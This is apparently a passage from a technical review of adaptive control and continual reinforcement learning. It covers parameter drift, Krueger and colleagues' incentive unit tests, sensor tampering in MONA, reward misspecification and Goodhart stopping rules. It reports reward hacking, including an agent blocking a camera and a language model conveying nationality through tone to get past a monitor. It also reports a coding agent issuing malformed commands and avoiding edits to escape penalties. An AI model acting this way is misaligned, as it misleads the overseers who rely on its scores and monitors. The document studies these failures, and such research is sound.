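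where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters that the controller adjusts. The ideal values are θ₁ = 0.9 and θ₂ = 1, which correct any deviation in one step. But every pair with θ₂ − θ₁ = 0.1 also keeps the output at 1 once it is there. At θ₁ = 1.8 and θ₂ = 1.9, a deviation changes sign at each step and shrinks by only a tenth. If θ₁ passes 1.9, deviations grow.

While the output stays at 1, the data contain no information about which of these pairs is in use. Small disturbances can push the parameters along the line until the output starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides information that the controller uses to readjust, and the output settles, possibly with another wrong pair. The drift can then begin again. Engineers call these episodes bursting. An operator watching only the output would see a long quiet period before each one.

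Persistent excitation is the condition that prevents this. Let φ be the vector of signals that the parameters multiply. It is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that, for every direction v of unit length and every starting time t,

∫ (φ · v)² dτ ≥ α, taken from t to t + T

This condition requires some variation in every direction within every window of length T. In Anderson's example, φ stays at (−1, 1), so its dot product with the direction (1, 1) is zero. θ₁ and θ₂ rise together in that direction, along the line of equally good pairs.

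Good control makes this condition harder to meet, because it removes the variation needed to identify the parameters. The engineer can add variation by moving the setpoint, but this disturbs the plant. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that, for a class of adaptive controllers, the signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance, so a noisier plant needs more deliberate variation. The frequency of the variation also matters. Rohrs and colleagues point out that the sine-wave commands that caused instability counted as exciting by the usual measure. They conclude that the excitation must come mainly from low frequencies, where the model is accurate.

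More data does not necessarily help when the controller's own choices generate it. When a self-tuning controller minimises a combined cost of error and effort, its estimates can settle on false values with positive probability. One remedy biases the estimates towards models with a low predicted cost, so that the controller tries them out. Luo and colleagues' chiller controller similarly gave up some performance to gain information when it tried uncertain actions.

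Many adaptive controllers work without persistent excitation, which Vernade and colleagues consider a notable achievement of the field. These controllers learn only as much as the task requires. This is efficient while conditions stay the same, but the remaining parameters can drift. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) presents a method whose estimates converge in the directions that the data excite and stay unchanged in the others. The unchanged estimates may still be wrong when new conditions make them relevant.

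### The classical repairs

Engineers responded to drift by changing the update law. The four standard repairs look like this in the tank example, with γ = 1:

| Repair | New gain law | Average rise of k at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | y², but only when y is beyond ±0.3 | About 0.0003 per second |
| Leakage, or σ-modification | y² − σk | Stops near k = 1 if σ = 0.01 |
| Projection | y² until k reaches a cap | 0.01 per second, then zero at the cap |
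| Normalisation | y²/(1 + y²) | About 0.0097 per second |

A dead zone stops the drift entirely if it is wider than any disturbance, so the engineer has to know how large disturbances can get. In the tank, normally distributed noise occasionally exceeds three standard deviations, and k still reaches 20 after about 18 hours. The dead zone also keeps the controller from learning from real errors smaller than the threshold.

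Leakage needs no such bound, but it pulls the gain towards zero even when zero is a poor value. At a leak rate of σ = 0.001 the tank's gain levels off at about 11, but at half that rate it does not level off before 20. Vernade and colleagues note that leakage and projection can leave a permanent error whose size depends on unknown quantities. For example, if water seeps into the tank at 0.1 cm per second, leakage with σ = 0.01 leaves the level 0.1 cm too high, even without noise. Leakage does not rule out bursting either, since *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (2025) cites a paper about bursting in systems that use it.

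Normalisation limits how fast the parameters move after a large error, but it does almost nothing to prevent slow drift, because the errors during drift are small.

Projection offers the strongest guarantee of the four. Hussain and colleagues prove that with a suitable cap, all signals stay bounded for any bounded command and for a class of neglected dynamics. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection for linear plants in which the controller can measure every state. But the cap must be high enough for the most demanding plant the controller may face and low enough to keep the loop stable, so the engineer needs to know something about the dynamics the model omits. For the tank, the stability limit is 2 divided by the lag. If wear doubled both lags to 0.2 seconds, the limit would fall from 20 to 10, and a cap of 15 would no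 longer guarantee stability.

A state that is guaranteed to stay bounded can still become very large. With the numbers that Hussain and colleagues give for Rohrs's plant, their formula allows the plant's state to reach more than 20 million times the largest command while the gain is at its cap. Actual behaviour may be far better than this worst case, but it need not be smooth. In a simulation with a constant command of 10, the gain left its cap and returned to it in an endless cycle.

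A safety envelope limits actions instead of parameters, and it can cause incorrect parameter updates. If the envelope clips a command, the plant misses its target because of the clipping, but the update law adjusts the parameters anyway. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a correction that accounts for the clipped amount when computing the error. With this correction, the signals stay bounded from any starting point if the plant is stable by itself. If it isn't, they are guaranteed to stay bounded only from a limited range of starting points.

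### Drift without exploitation

Exploitation improves the proxy, whereas the drifting gain in the tank worsens both the measured error and the true error, because the pump injects more noise as k rises. The drift comes from accumulated noise and no reward reinforces it, so it can occur without any of the three conditions for exploitation.

A controller that exploits a faulty sensor therefore shows an improving score in the records, while the tank's score hardly changes until shortly before the loop fails. At k = 10 the average squared reading is only 10% worse than at the start, although the gain is already halfway through its range. The controller would probably pass a performance test at that point. A more useful test would measure how much further the gain could rise before the loop became unstable.

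The remedies differ too. A more faithful proxy would not stop the drift, because even a perfectly calibrated sensor has noise, and a dead zone would not stop a controller from exploiting a large, persistent sensor error. Fixed limits on parameters can help against both, as the 45°F setpoint cap did in the chiller example.

Learners that follow a reward can also drift. Where the reward is flat, the REINFORCE gradient estimate averages zero, but each update still moves the parameters slightly at random. If every five-minute update shifted a setpoint by 0.01°F in a random direction, the setpoint would typically be about 0.2°F from its starting value after a day and 3°F after a year. This drift is much slower than the tank's steady climb, and any slope in the reward would counteract it.

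### Adaptive control and machine learning

Leakage in adaptive control has the same form as weight decay, a standard machine-learning technique that pulls a network's parameters towards zero. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that many modifications of adaptive update laws were first made to protect against unmodelled dynamics. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) addresses the problem that Rohrs and colleagues raised, and notes that a general solution from 1988 guaranteed only negligible robustness when the plant's parameters were very uncertain.

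Vernade and colleagues compare persistent excitation to exploration, and the matching assumption to the assumption that the best policy lies within the class a learner can represent. They also say that control engineers expect a proof of stability as evidence of success, whereas reinforcement learning researchers have mostly relied on benchmark scores, often from simulators where a crash does no damage. They propose using a reinforcement learner to make the high-level decisions, with an adaptive controller beneath it.

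The classical proofs do not transfer easily to a neural network that keeps learning. They work best when the parameters enter the equations linearly, so many adaptive controllers with deep networks adjust only the outer layer. Annaswamy and Fradkov expect a thoroughly trained network controller to be highly prone to bursting if the plant later changes in an unforeseen way, and they describe the analysis of such a system as an open problem.

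*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a class of nonlinear plants when the model's error stays below a threshold, and it discusses using neural networks as the model. A deeper or wider network may fit the plant more closely, but it can also lower the error threshold.

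## Toy experiments on learners that change their own conditions

Stability proofs show whether a controller's signals stay bounded, but not whether a learner will raise its score by changing the conditions under which it is scored. Researchers have studied this behavior mostly in toy environments, which are small enough for the experimenter to know every route to a higher score in advance.

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A working collision alarm causes such a shift, as its designers intend, because drivers who hear it avoid crashing. Winter snow also shifts the inputs of a crash-prediction system trained in summer, but the system does not cause that change. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) models both sources of change together and examines how fast the data can shift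 before the usual statistical guarantees fail.

In a cooling plant, almost every action changes the conditions the controller later faces, since the cooling delivered now affects the temperatures measured later. Such a change is a problem when it raises a learner's score in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning what its readers like, but also by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

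### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims about an incentive for a behaviour. The incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

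In the earlier example, where savings are measured against a controller's own first week, the incentive to waste energy that week exists for any controller. It is hidden from a learner with a fifteen-minute horizon. A learner with a horizon of several months might have the incentive revealed to it and still not act on it, perhaps because it never tried wasting energy.

Causal diagrams like those Everitt and colleagues use can identify incentives that may be present, but whether a learner pursues them depends on the learning algorithm. Good behaviour alone cannot show whether an incentive is hidden from the learner or the learner just hasn't found it yet. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

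### The two unit tests

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the current expected error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step instead of having variance σ². Raising the second prediction from zero to just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² from the error one step later. This lowers the long-run error if σ² is greater than 0.25. A learner that only reduces its current error should keep predicting zero.

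The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step and costs a full point at the next one. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. The learner uses REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so only the current reward counts and it should learn to defect. (With a discount factor above ½, cooperating would be the better choice.)

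The test counts cooperation as a failure even though it earns more reward. The designer wants a learner that ignores future rewards, because a distributional shift can only affect later rewards and such a learner has no reason to cause one. If the learner cooperates anyway, some part of the training process is favouring actions for their later effects.

Plain short-sighted learners passed both tests, with almost no exceptions.

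### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20%. It also randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Engineers use it to tune those settings, but it also copies the learners' parameters, so it can directly select a behaviour. In both tests, the score was the performance on the last step of the interval.

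With this outer loop, the learners often failed both tests, even though the rewards and the short-sighted inner learners were unchanged. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 on the second test. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. They were also more common with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy.

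Failures occurred even with an interval of one step, where the outer loop scores each learner on the same single reward that the learner uses. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns ½, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. At the next step the original defector earns −½, because it defected the step before, while the copy earns ½. If the example continues with the same payoffs, both defectors soon earn −½ while the three cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators. A high score therefore partly reflects a learner's previous action.

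Another experiment used REINFORCE as the outer loop, maximising total reward over the interval, to test whether the problem was specific to population-based training. Learners again cooperated, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

These failure rates do not show how large the effect would be in a real plant, because the strength of selection depends on the size of the exploit, the noise and the amount of data, which a toy environment does not measure for a plant. In the second test, the later gain is twice the immediate loss and arrives at the next step, with no random noise. Suppose instead that engineers compare two versions of a cooling controller by their monthly energy bills, and one version saves 1% through an exploit. If weather and occupancy vary each bill independently by about 5% (one standard deviation), the exploiting version has the lower bill in about 56% of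 comparisons. If the engineers average 100 bills for each version, it has the lower average in about 92%.

### A failure without an outer loop

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, sometimes failed the second test without any outer loop. The agent ignored future rewards and took the action with the higher estimated value, except in 10% of steps, when it chose at random. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

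The cause is a correlation between previous and current actions in the data. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But an agent tends to repeat its actions, so most of its defections follow a defection and earn −½, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0.

The payoffs may explain how this can persist. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection earns ½ and raises the estimated value of defecting. When that estimate exceeds the estimated value of cooperating, the agent starts to defect repeatedly. It earns ½ the first time and −½ each time after that, so the estimate falls again. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed close to −0.07, and the failures lasted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

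The result is fragile, though. Only 10 of 30 runs failed, and in all 10 the agent began by cooperating and had an artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting. Without that kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but gives little reason to expect such failures often.

The result also depends on the agent being unable to observe its previous action. If it could, it would learn that defecting earns more reward whatever it did before. Heat stored in a building's concrete could have a similar effect on a cooling controller that does not measure it. If today's settings usually resemble yesterday's, the controller may attribute the effects of yesterday's settings to today's.

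### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then raises the score of the next learner to arrive, which is a competitor, so cooperating no longer gives it an advantage. If there are more learners than steps in the outer loop's interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop acts.

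In the unit tests, context swapping reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners, except in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation was still as high as 20%. Context swapping also eliminated the Q-learning failures.

It did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. Adding population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience.

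Some of this shift would have happened anyway, because Krueger and colleagues built it into the simulation. When learners with the same accuracy were compared, the outer loop increased the shift only above 60% accuracy and reduced it at low accuracy. A learner may therefore have to perform fairly well before it can gain from changing its audience. The results also required a nearly even mix of readers at the start and a readership that changed faster than its interests.

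Krueger and colleagues think context swapping failed here because the copies diverged, so the best behaviour in one was no longer the best in another. Rotating controllers between plants could fail for the same reason. The 104 units in the hotel described earlier are similar, but a sunny room needs different control from a shaded one. If the units share a chilled-water supply, they also violate the assumption that the copies do not influence one another. Rotation is not possible where there is only one chiller plant.

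### Why offline training may not be enough

A common way to hide these incentives is to train offline, on data the learner cannot influence while it learns. Krueger and colleagues call this "potentially brittle" if practitioners do not understand what could reveal the incentives. A frozen policy depends on the same protection, which ends once anything around the policy selects for its effects on the plant.

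Engineers who keep whichever version has the lowest monthly energy bill act as an outer loop, even if they train every version offline from old logs and freeze it while it runs. An update gate that ranks candidates by a measured score could apply similar selection. The engineers might not notice that they had revealed an incentive, because they would not have changed the reward or the learning algorithm.

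### Blocking the camera

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to a simple case of sensor tampering. An agent in a grid world earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice. This increases its total score if the second box takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

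Agents that planned over long horizons learned to block the camera, while agents that optimised only the next reward did not. The latter could still do the task if the reward included an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later, made without waiting to see what happens. The experimenters calculated this score from a policy that did not tamper. When they made the score noisier, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task, but some horizons still gave good performance without tampering.

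Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. Their proof concerns the agent's own objective, and the unit tests show how an outer loop can reintroduce the incentive. A short horizon also does not prevent an exploit that is rewarded within a single step, such as shutting a valve to collect an energy bonus.

Another of their experiments shows that a learner can exploit a frozen component to which it feeds information. A language model summarised a loan application, and a decision was then made from the summary alone. The experimenters arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In one version, they scored each summary by passing it to a frozen decision model and checking that model's decision. The learner began to convey nationality through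 the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on that tone.

A plant could have a similar arrangement if a frozen control policy used forecasts from a model that kept learning. The hotel's valve policy does not yet use the temperature forecasts. If it did, the forecasts could affect the temperatures being predicted, and the forecaster might reduce its error by making those temperatures easier to predict. The unit tests suggest that its one-step error correction would usually not lead it to act on this incentive, but an outer loop that chose among forecasters by accuracy could.

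### More capable learners and misspecified rewards

The experiments so far mostly concern a learner's ability to look ahead. A learner that becomes better at optimising can also exploit a faulty proxy, even without looking further ahead. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in an Atari game. They trained each policy on a proxy and scored it on a separate "true" reward. For five of the nine proxies, more capable policies did worse on the true reward. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

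One of the sudden drops occurred in a traffic simulation where a learned policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true reward rose as average journey time fell, while the proxy reward rose with average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the other cars. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road, which let motorway traffic flow freely and raised the average speed. The stopped cars never finished their journeys, and average journey time increased.

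The glucose task resembles plant control more closely. Every five minutes the policy reads a simulated diabetic patient's glucose level through a noisy sensor and chooses an insulin dose. The proxy is a medical measure of risk, and the true reward is based on the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the total cost rose gradually with network size, without a phase transition.

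Whether this is exploitation is debatable, since many patients would prefer the lower risk. The result depends on treating cost as the true objective and health as its proxy. Counting it as one of five failures may therefore overstate the case, but it shows that a proxy can leave out a cost that somebody has to pay.

Pan and colleagues mostly varied network size, which usually stays the same after deployment. They also varied three other things that could change in a plant:

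- Training time. In an Atari game with too small a penalty for jerky movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.
- Action resolution. When the traffic policy could set acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell.
- Observation quality. More testing for infection in the epidemic simulation left the proxy reward about the same and slightly lowered the true reward, which included a political cost that the proxy ignored.

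The result on training time is the most directly relevant to continual learning, but it comes from one game. The other two results suggest that better valves or sensors could make a faulty proxy more harmful, even with the same learning algorithm. None of these simulated environments aged or developed a new fault while the policy was learning.

In a different version of the Atari game, training produced some policies that exploited a simulator bug. The bug stopped their plane at the start of the level while the game continued, which earned them a high score for survival.

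A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not prevent these failures, and in most of the tasks the correlation was still positive after training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) revisits the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks and finds that every proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible starting policy. A proxy that tracked comfort or efficiency well under an old controller may therefore fail once a learner optimises it.

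Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. One detector gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 89% of the time in one traffic task, but only 45% of the time in the epidemic task, below the 50% expected by chance. *Correlated Proxies* suggests this may be because small differences in action can lead to very different states. The paper therefore compares policies by their *occupancy measure*, which is how often they reach each state and take each action there. Limiting changes in this measure prevented exploitation better than limiting changes in the actions alone.

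*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies for the same three tasks using only the proxy, and evaluates them by the worst reward they could earn under any true objective that correlates with the proxy. In the traffic task, the distance between cars was the part of the reward most vulnerable to exploitation.

### Goodhart's law and early stopping

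Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for cases where optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated small random environments, such as grids and trees, and paired each true reward with a series of proxies increasingly different from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This rate applies to their random sample, and there is no reason to expect the same rate among proxies that engineers choose for plants.

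The explanation is geometric. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point η in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The policy's expected reward is the dot product η · R, where R lists the reward for each pair. The possible points form a shape with flat sides, and training moves the point through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

A two-dimensional example shows how improving a proxy can lower the true reward. Suppose the proxy increases towards the east and the true reward increases in a direction 60° north of east. Walking east raises the proxy by 1 per metre and the true reward by 0.5. The walker then reaches a wall that runs south-east. Following the wall raises the proxy by 0.71 per metre but lowers the true reward by 0.26. The only sign in the proxy score that the true reward is falling is its slower rise.

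Karwowski and colleagues use that slowdown to decide when to stop. If θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, training should stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain per unit of distance)

In the example, θ is 60° and the steepest gain is 1, so the threshold is 0.87. The walker stops at the wall, where the gain falls to 0.71. If θ were only 10°, the threshold would be 0.17, and the walker could safely follow the wall.

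The guarantee holds only if the true angle is no larger than θ. If it is larger, the rule may do no better than unlimited optimisation. The claim that the stopping point is the best available in the worst case also assumes that each unit of movement gains less proxy reward than the one before. If that assumption fails, training may stop at a poor point, but the true reward still won't have started to fall. The theory also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and the rule requires the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate in a large system.

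In the experiments, the rule always prevented the decline. It also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment type, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall. The losses were smaller when θ was small. Shortening the learner's horizon also made the declines less severe, but the correlation was very weak (about 0.07).

This is a formal reason to stop learning, but it does not support freezing whatever policy training produces. A policy trained until its proxy score levels off may already be well past the point where the rule would have stopped training, and freezing it would preserve the resulting loss.

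The proof also assumes that the environment and both rewards stay the same. In a plant, scale in a heat exchanger changes which states a policy reaches, and a sensor fault can widen the angle between the measured reward and the real outcome. A value of θ that was valid at commissioning may then be too small, so the rule gives no assurance about further learning. Karwowski and colleagues outline a procedure for cases where checking the true reward is possible but takes time or money. Training pauses when the rule requires it, the check produces a better proxy and a smaller θ, and training resumes. For a chiller plant, the check might be a technician calibrating the supply-water sensor against a reference thermometer, after which the controller would learn until the rule paused it again.

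## Simulations of plants that change: what fixed policies lose and learners risk

Pausing a controller's learning does no harm while its plant stays the same. Once the plant changes, the paused policy may no longer suit it, which is the main reason to let a deployed controller keep learning. Behdin and colleagues make the fullest case for this in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They call the usual practice of freezing a policy after training "train-then-fix" and accept that it has produced landmark results, including policies that steered stratospheric balloons and controlled fusion reactors. They argue that it worked because those deployments were brief, or because the environment was stable or easy to simulate. A chiller plant, by contrast, runs for many years and wears the whole time.

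### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after deployment:

- The controller's own actions. A ride-hailing service that sends a driver across town changes where its drivers are for the next request. This is auto-induced distributional shift under another name.
- The environment, through seasons, ageing hardware or shifts in demand.
- The goals, when operators or regulators revise what they want.
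- New situations that no finite training could include, some of them rare and very costly.

The case for learning from reward after deployment is stronger for some of these sources of change than for others. It is strongest for ageing, because nobody knows in advance how fast a particular heat exchanger will foul, and the effect shows up in the data every day. It is weaker for new goals, because the people who set them can rewrite the reward and retrain the policy at the time. It is also weaker for the effects of the controller's own actions, since a policy trained on a plant or in a good simulator has already met many of them. For rare disasters, a controller that learns from experience has to go through one to learn about it.

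*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. It treats learning as a search through a set of fixed behaviours. As *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates it, an agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one of these behaviours permanently. Behdin and colleagues argue that in most real deployments, no fixed policy within the agent's reach is optimal in every situation it will meet. If a reward signal still shows how well the agent is doing, the best agent keeps using it. They exempt cases such as a program that has solved checkers and has nothing left to learn.

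If the premise is true, the conclusion follows almost by definition, but it is about the best possible agent. An operator has to choose an actual learning algorithm, which may do worse than a good frozen policy. "Best" also means scoring highest on the chosen performance measure. In the chiller plant with the faulty pipe sensor, the best agent by measured reward is the one that gets the water to 47°F soonest.

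Some evidence suggests that ordinary algorithms also benefit from continued learning. Behdin and colleagues cite a simulation by Abel and co-authors in which a learner with a constant step size consistently outperformed one whose learning tapered off. They also cite work from 2007 in which continued adjustment worked better even in an unchanging environment, because the learner could not observe the full state. A cooling controller's readings also leave out a good deal, such as the heat stored in walls.

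Their two commercial examples come from outside physical plants. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders, which has updated itself from live results since 2021, brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor, which makes coding software, retrains its code-completion model on users' responses about every two hours. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

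Cursor has since reported exploits in a related product, a coding agent that learns from live use (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Cursor originally discarded training examples with malformed commands, so the agent learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes such exploits easier to catch, because real users object to behaviour that a simulated benchmark might not penalise. In a chiller plant, the nearest equivalent to those users is a tenant in a warm room, who might not complain if the water were two degrees too warm.

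### A pendulum that rusts

Behdin and colleagues illustrate the cost of freezing with a small simulation called Rusting Pendulum. A motor has to swing a hinged rod up from its hanging position and keep it upright. At each step the controller reads the rod's position and speed, chooses one of seven torques, and receives the reward

−(angle² + 0.1 × speed² + 0.001 × torque²)

where the angle is the distance from upright. Friction in the joint grows roughly with the square of time, plus some noise. One controller learns at every step of a single run of 250,000 steps. The other runs copies of the first one's policy, taken every 30,000 steps, and never updates them.

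The later frozen copies do as well as the learner on a pendulum that does not rust, but they get worse on one that does, because a policy learned at low friction applies too little torque to recover when friction is high. The learner stays close to its best performance as the pendulum rusts. Behdin and colleagues saw the same trend across 30 runs, though they note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

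The second controller seems closer to periodic retraining than to a policy frozen for good, since it gets a new copy about eight times. It loses because friction grows so much between copies. A rough calculation shows how much the speed of wear matters. Suppose wear moves a plant's best setpoint by d degrees a day, and the cost of a wrong setpoint grows with the square of the error. A policy that engineers retrain perfectly every T days has an average squared error of d²T²/3. A fast continual learner avoids this lag, but its exploration and noisy updates keep it moving around the best setpoint, with a typical error s. Periodic retraining is then cheaper whenever

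T < √3 · s/d

With invented values of s = 0.2°F and d = 0.01°F, engineers could wait up to 35 days between retrainings. If the best setpoint moved by 0.1°F a day instead, they could wait only 3.5 days.

Only the joint rusts in this simulation, and the reward comes from the rod's true angle. If the reward came instead from an angle sensor that had slipped by 0.1 radians, or about 6°, the learner would score highest by holding the rod about 6° off vertical, since torque counts for little in the reward. Its score would look nearly perfect. A frozen policy using the same sensor would also aim for the wrong angle. Behdin and colleagues' restriction to trustworthy rewards excludes this variant, and it may exclude a plant with ageing sensors too.

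### What a frozen model loses between seasons

A building's operating conditions change between summer and winter much faster than its pipes wear. In *ADAPT*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict indoor conditions, using one season for training and the other for testing, without retraining. Their simulator, calibrated with more than 9,000 operating records, represents a seven-zone office in Hebei, China.

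| Predictive model | Room-temperature error, summer to winter | Winter to summer |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model with a heat-balance penalty | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| Diffusion model alone | 16.1% | 9.6% |
| MambaFormer, a sequence model | 43.2% | 34.0% |
| Variational autoencoder | 45.0% | 38.2% |

The errors are percentages of the average value. A diffusion model generates a forecast by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The penalty discourages forecasts in which a room gains or loses more heat than its walls, neighbours, occupants, sunlight and air conditioning can account for.

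Yang and colleagues froze the predictive model and trained a policy that used its forecasts, so these errors do not directly measure what a frozen policy would lose. A policy trained on a full year of data would also face a smaller shift. The comparison still suggests that part of the loss from freezing comes from how the frozen component represents the plant, and that engineers can reduce that part before deployment. However, a penalty five times as heavy made the overall error slightly higher than using no penalty.

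### Whether fixed policies fail safely

Rusting Pendulum supports Behdin and colleagues' claim that frozen policies degrade. The position paper also claims that they degrade unsafely, but that depends on the state in which a failing policy leaves the plant. A rusted pendulum hangs still and harms nothing. A cooling policy that no longer suits its plant may only waste energy, or it may let servers overheat. If they start to overheat, a fallback controller can take over once the readings cross a limit, provided the sensors still work.

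Behdin and colleagues also point to the large literature on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that safety requires adaptation. But *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods in that literature assume a fixed environment. These methods show how a learner might stay within its limits while it learns about a stable plant, which is a different problem from staying within them as the plant wears.

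The position paper's practical advice is more cautious than its thesis. The paper recommends that practitioners keep a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly, and that they ask whether the system receives continuing feedback, whether performance degrades without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is "costly, slow, or insufficient". The last answer may well be no for a chiller plant whose controller retrains cheaply every night.

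### Keeping to a limit while learning

Coursey and colleagues tested whether learners can adapt to sudden changes, stay within a limit and remember what they learned earlier. Doing worse on an old task after learning a new one is often called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a cooling controller that trains all winter may lose the settings it needs in July.

Two of the three simulations reward a robot for running but set a speed limit. One uses Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional robot with two legs, which loses its back or front leg and later gets it back, with a change every million steps. The other uses an ant-like robot that loses its two front or two back legs in the same way. In the third, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. It should avoid tipping a coffee mug that is in the way.

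The main defence against forgetting in the study is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of a weight after an earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how much the weight mattered for that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes important weights hard to change, which in effect freezes part of the network.

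Coursey and colleagues compared eight methods, with five runs of each. These are some of their results for Half-Cheetah, where forgetting is a fraction of the reward range and cost rises with time spent over the speed limit:

| Method | Treatment of the limit and of old tasks | Reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores both | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | Protects old weights | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
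| CPO | Constrains each update | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| CPPO-PID | Adjusts a penalty for violations | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 |
| Safe EWC | Protects old weights and subtracts violations from the reward | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Coursey and colleagues conclude that keeping to safety limits and avoiding forgetting are in fundamental tension. The table only partly supports this, since CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO with EWC and had less than a tenth of its safety cost. Much of the apparent tension comes from CPO. CPO was also the only method that forgot much on the ant, although most of the others were still improving and had less performance to lose.

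Safety and task completion conflicted more clearly on the robot arm. CPO completed 85% of tasks. Safe EWC had about a third of CPO's safety penalty but completed only 14%, and CPPO-PID had the lowest penalty and completed 1%.

Violations tended to rise just after a task changed, even though the limits stayed the same. Under CPO, the arm tipped the mug more when it switched from the faucet task to the button task, and again when the button task returned. The hours after someone replaces a pump may likewise be the riskiest for a learning controller, even if the temperature limits have not changed.

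When Coursey and colleagues moved the safety penalty from the reward to the training loss, the safety cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak there. But all the published figures for this version are identical to those for PPO with EWC and no penalty, so the penalty may have had no effect. Adding a recorded cost to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged unless the algorithm also computes how the cost depends on the parameters.

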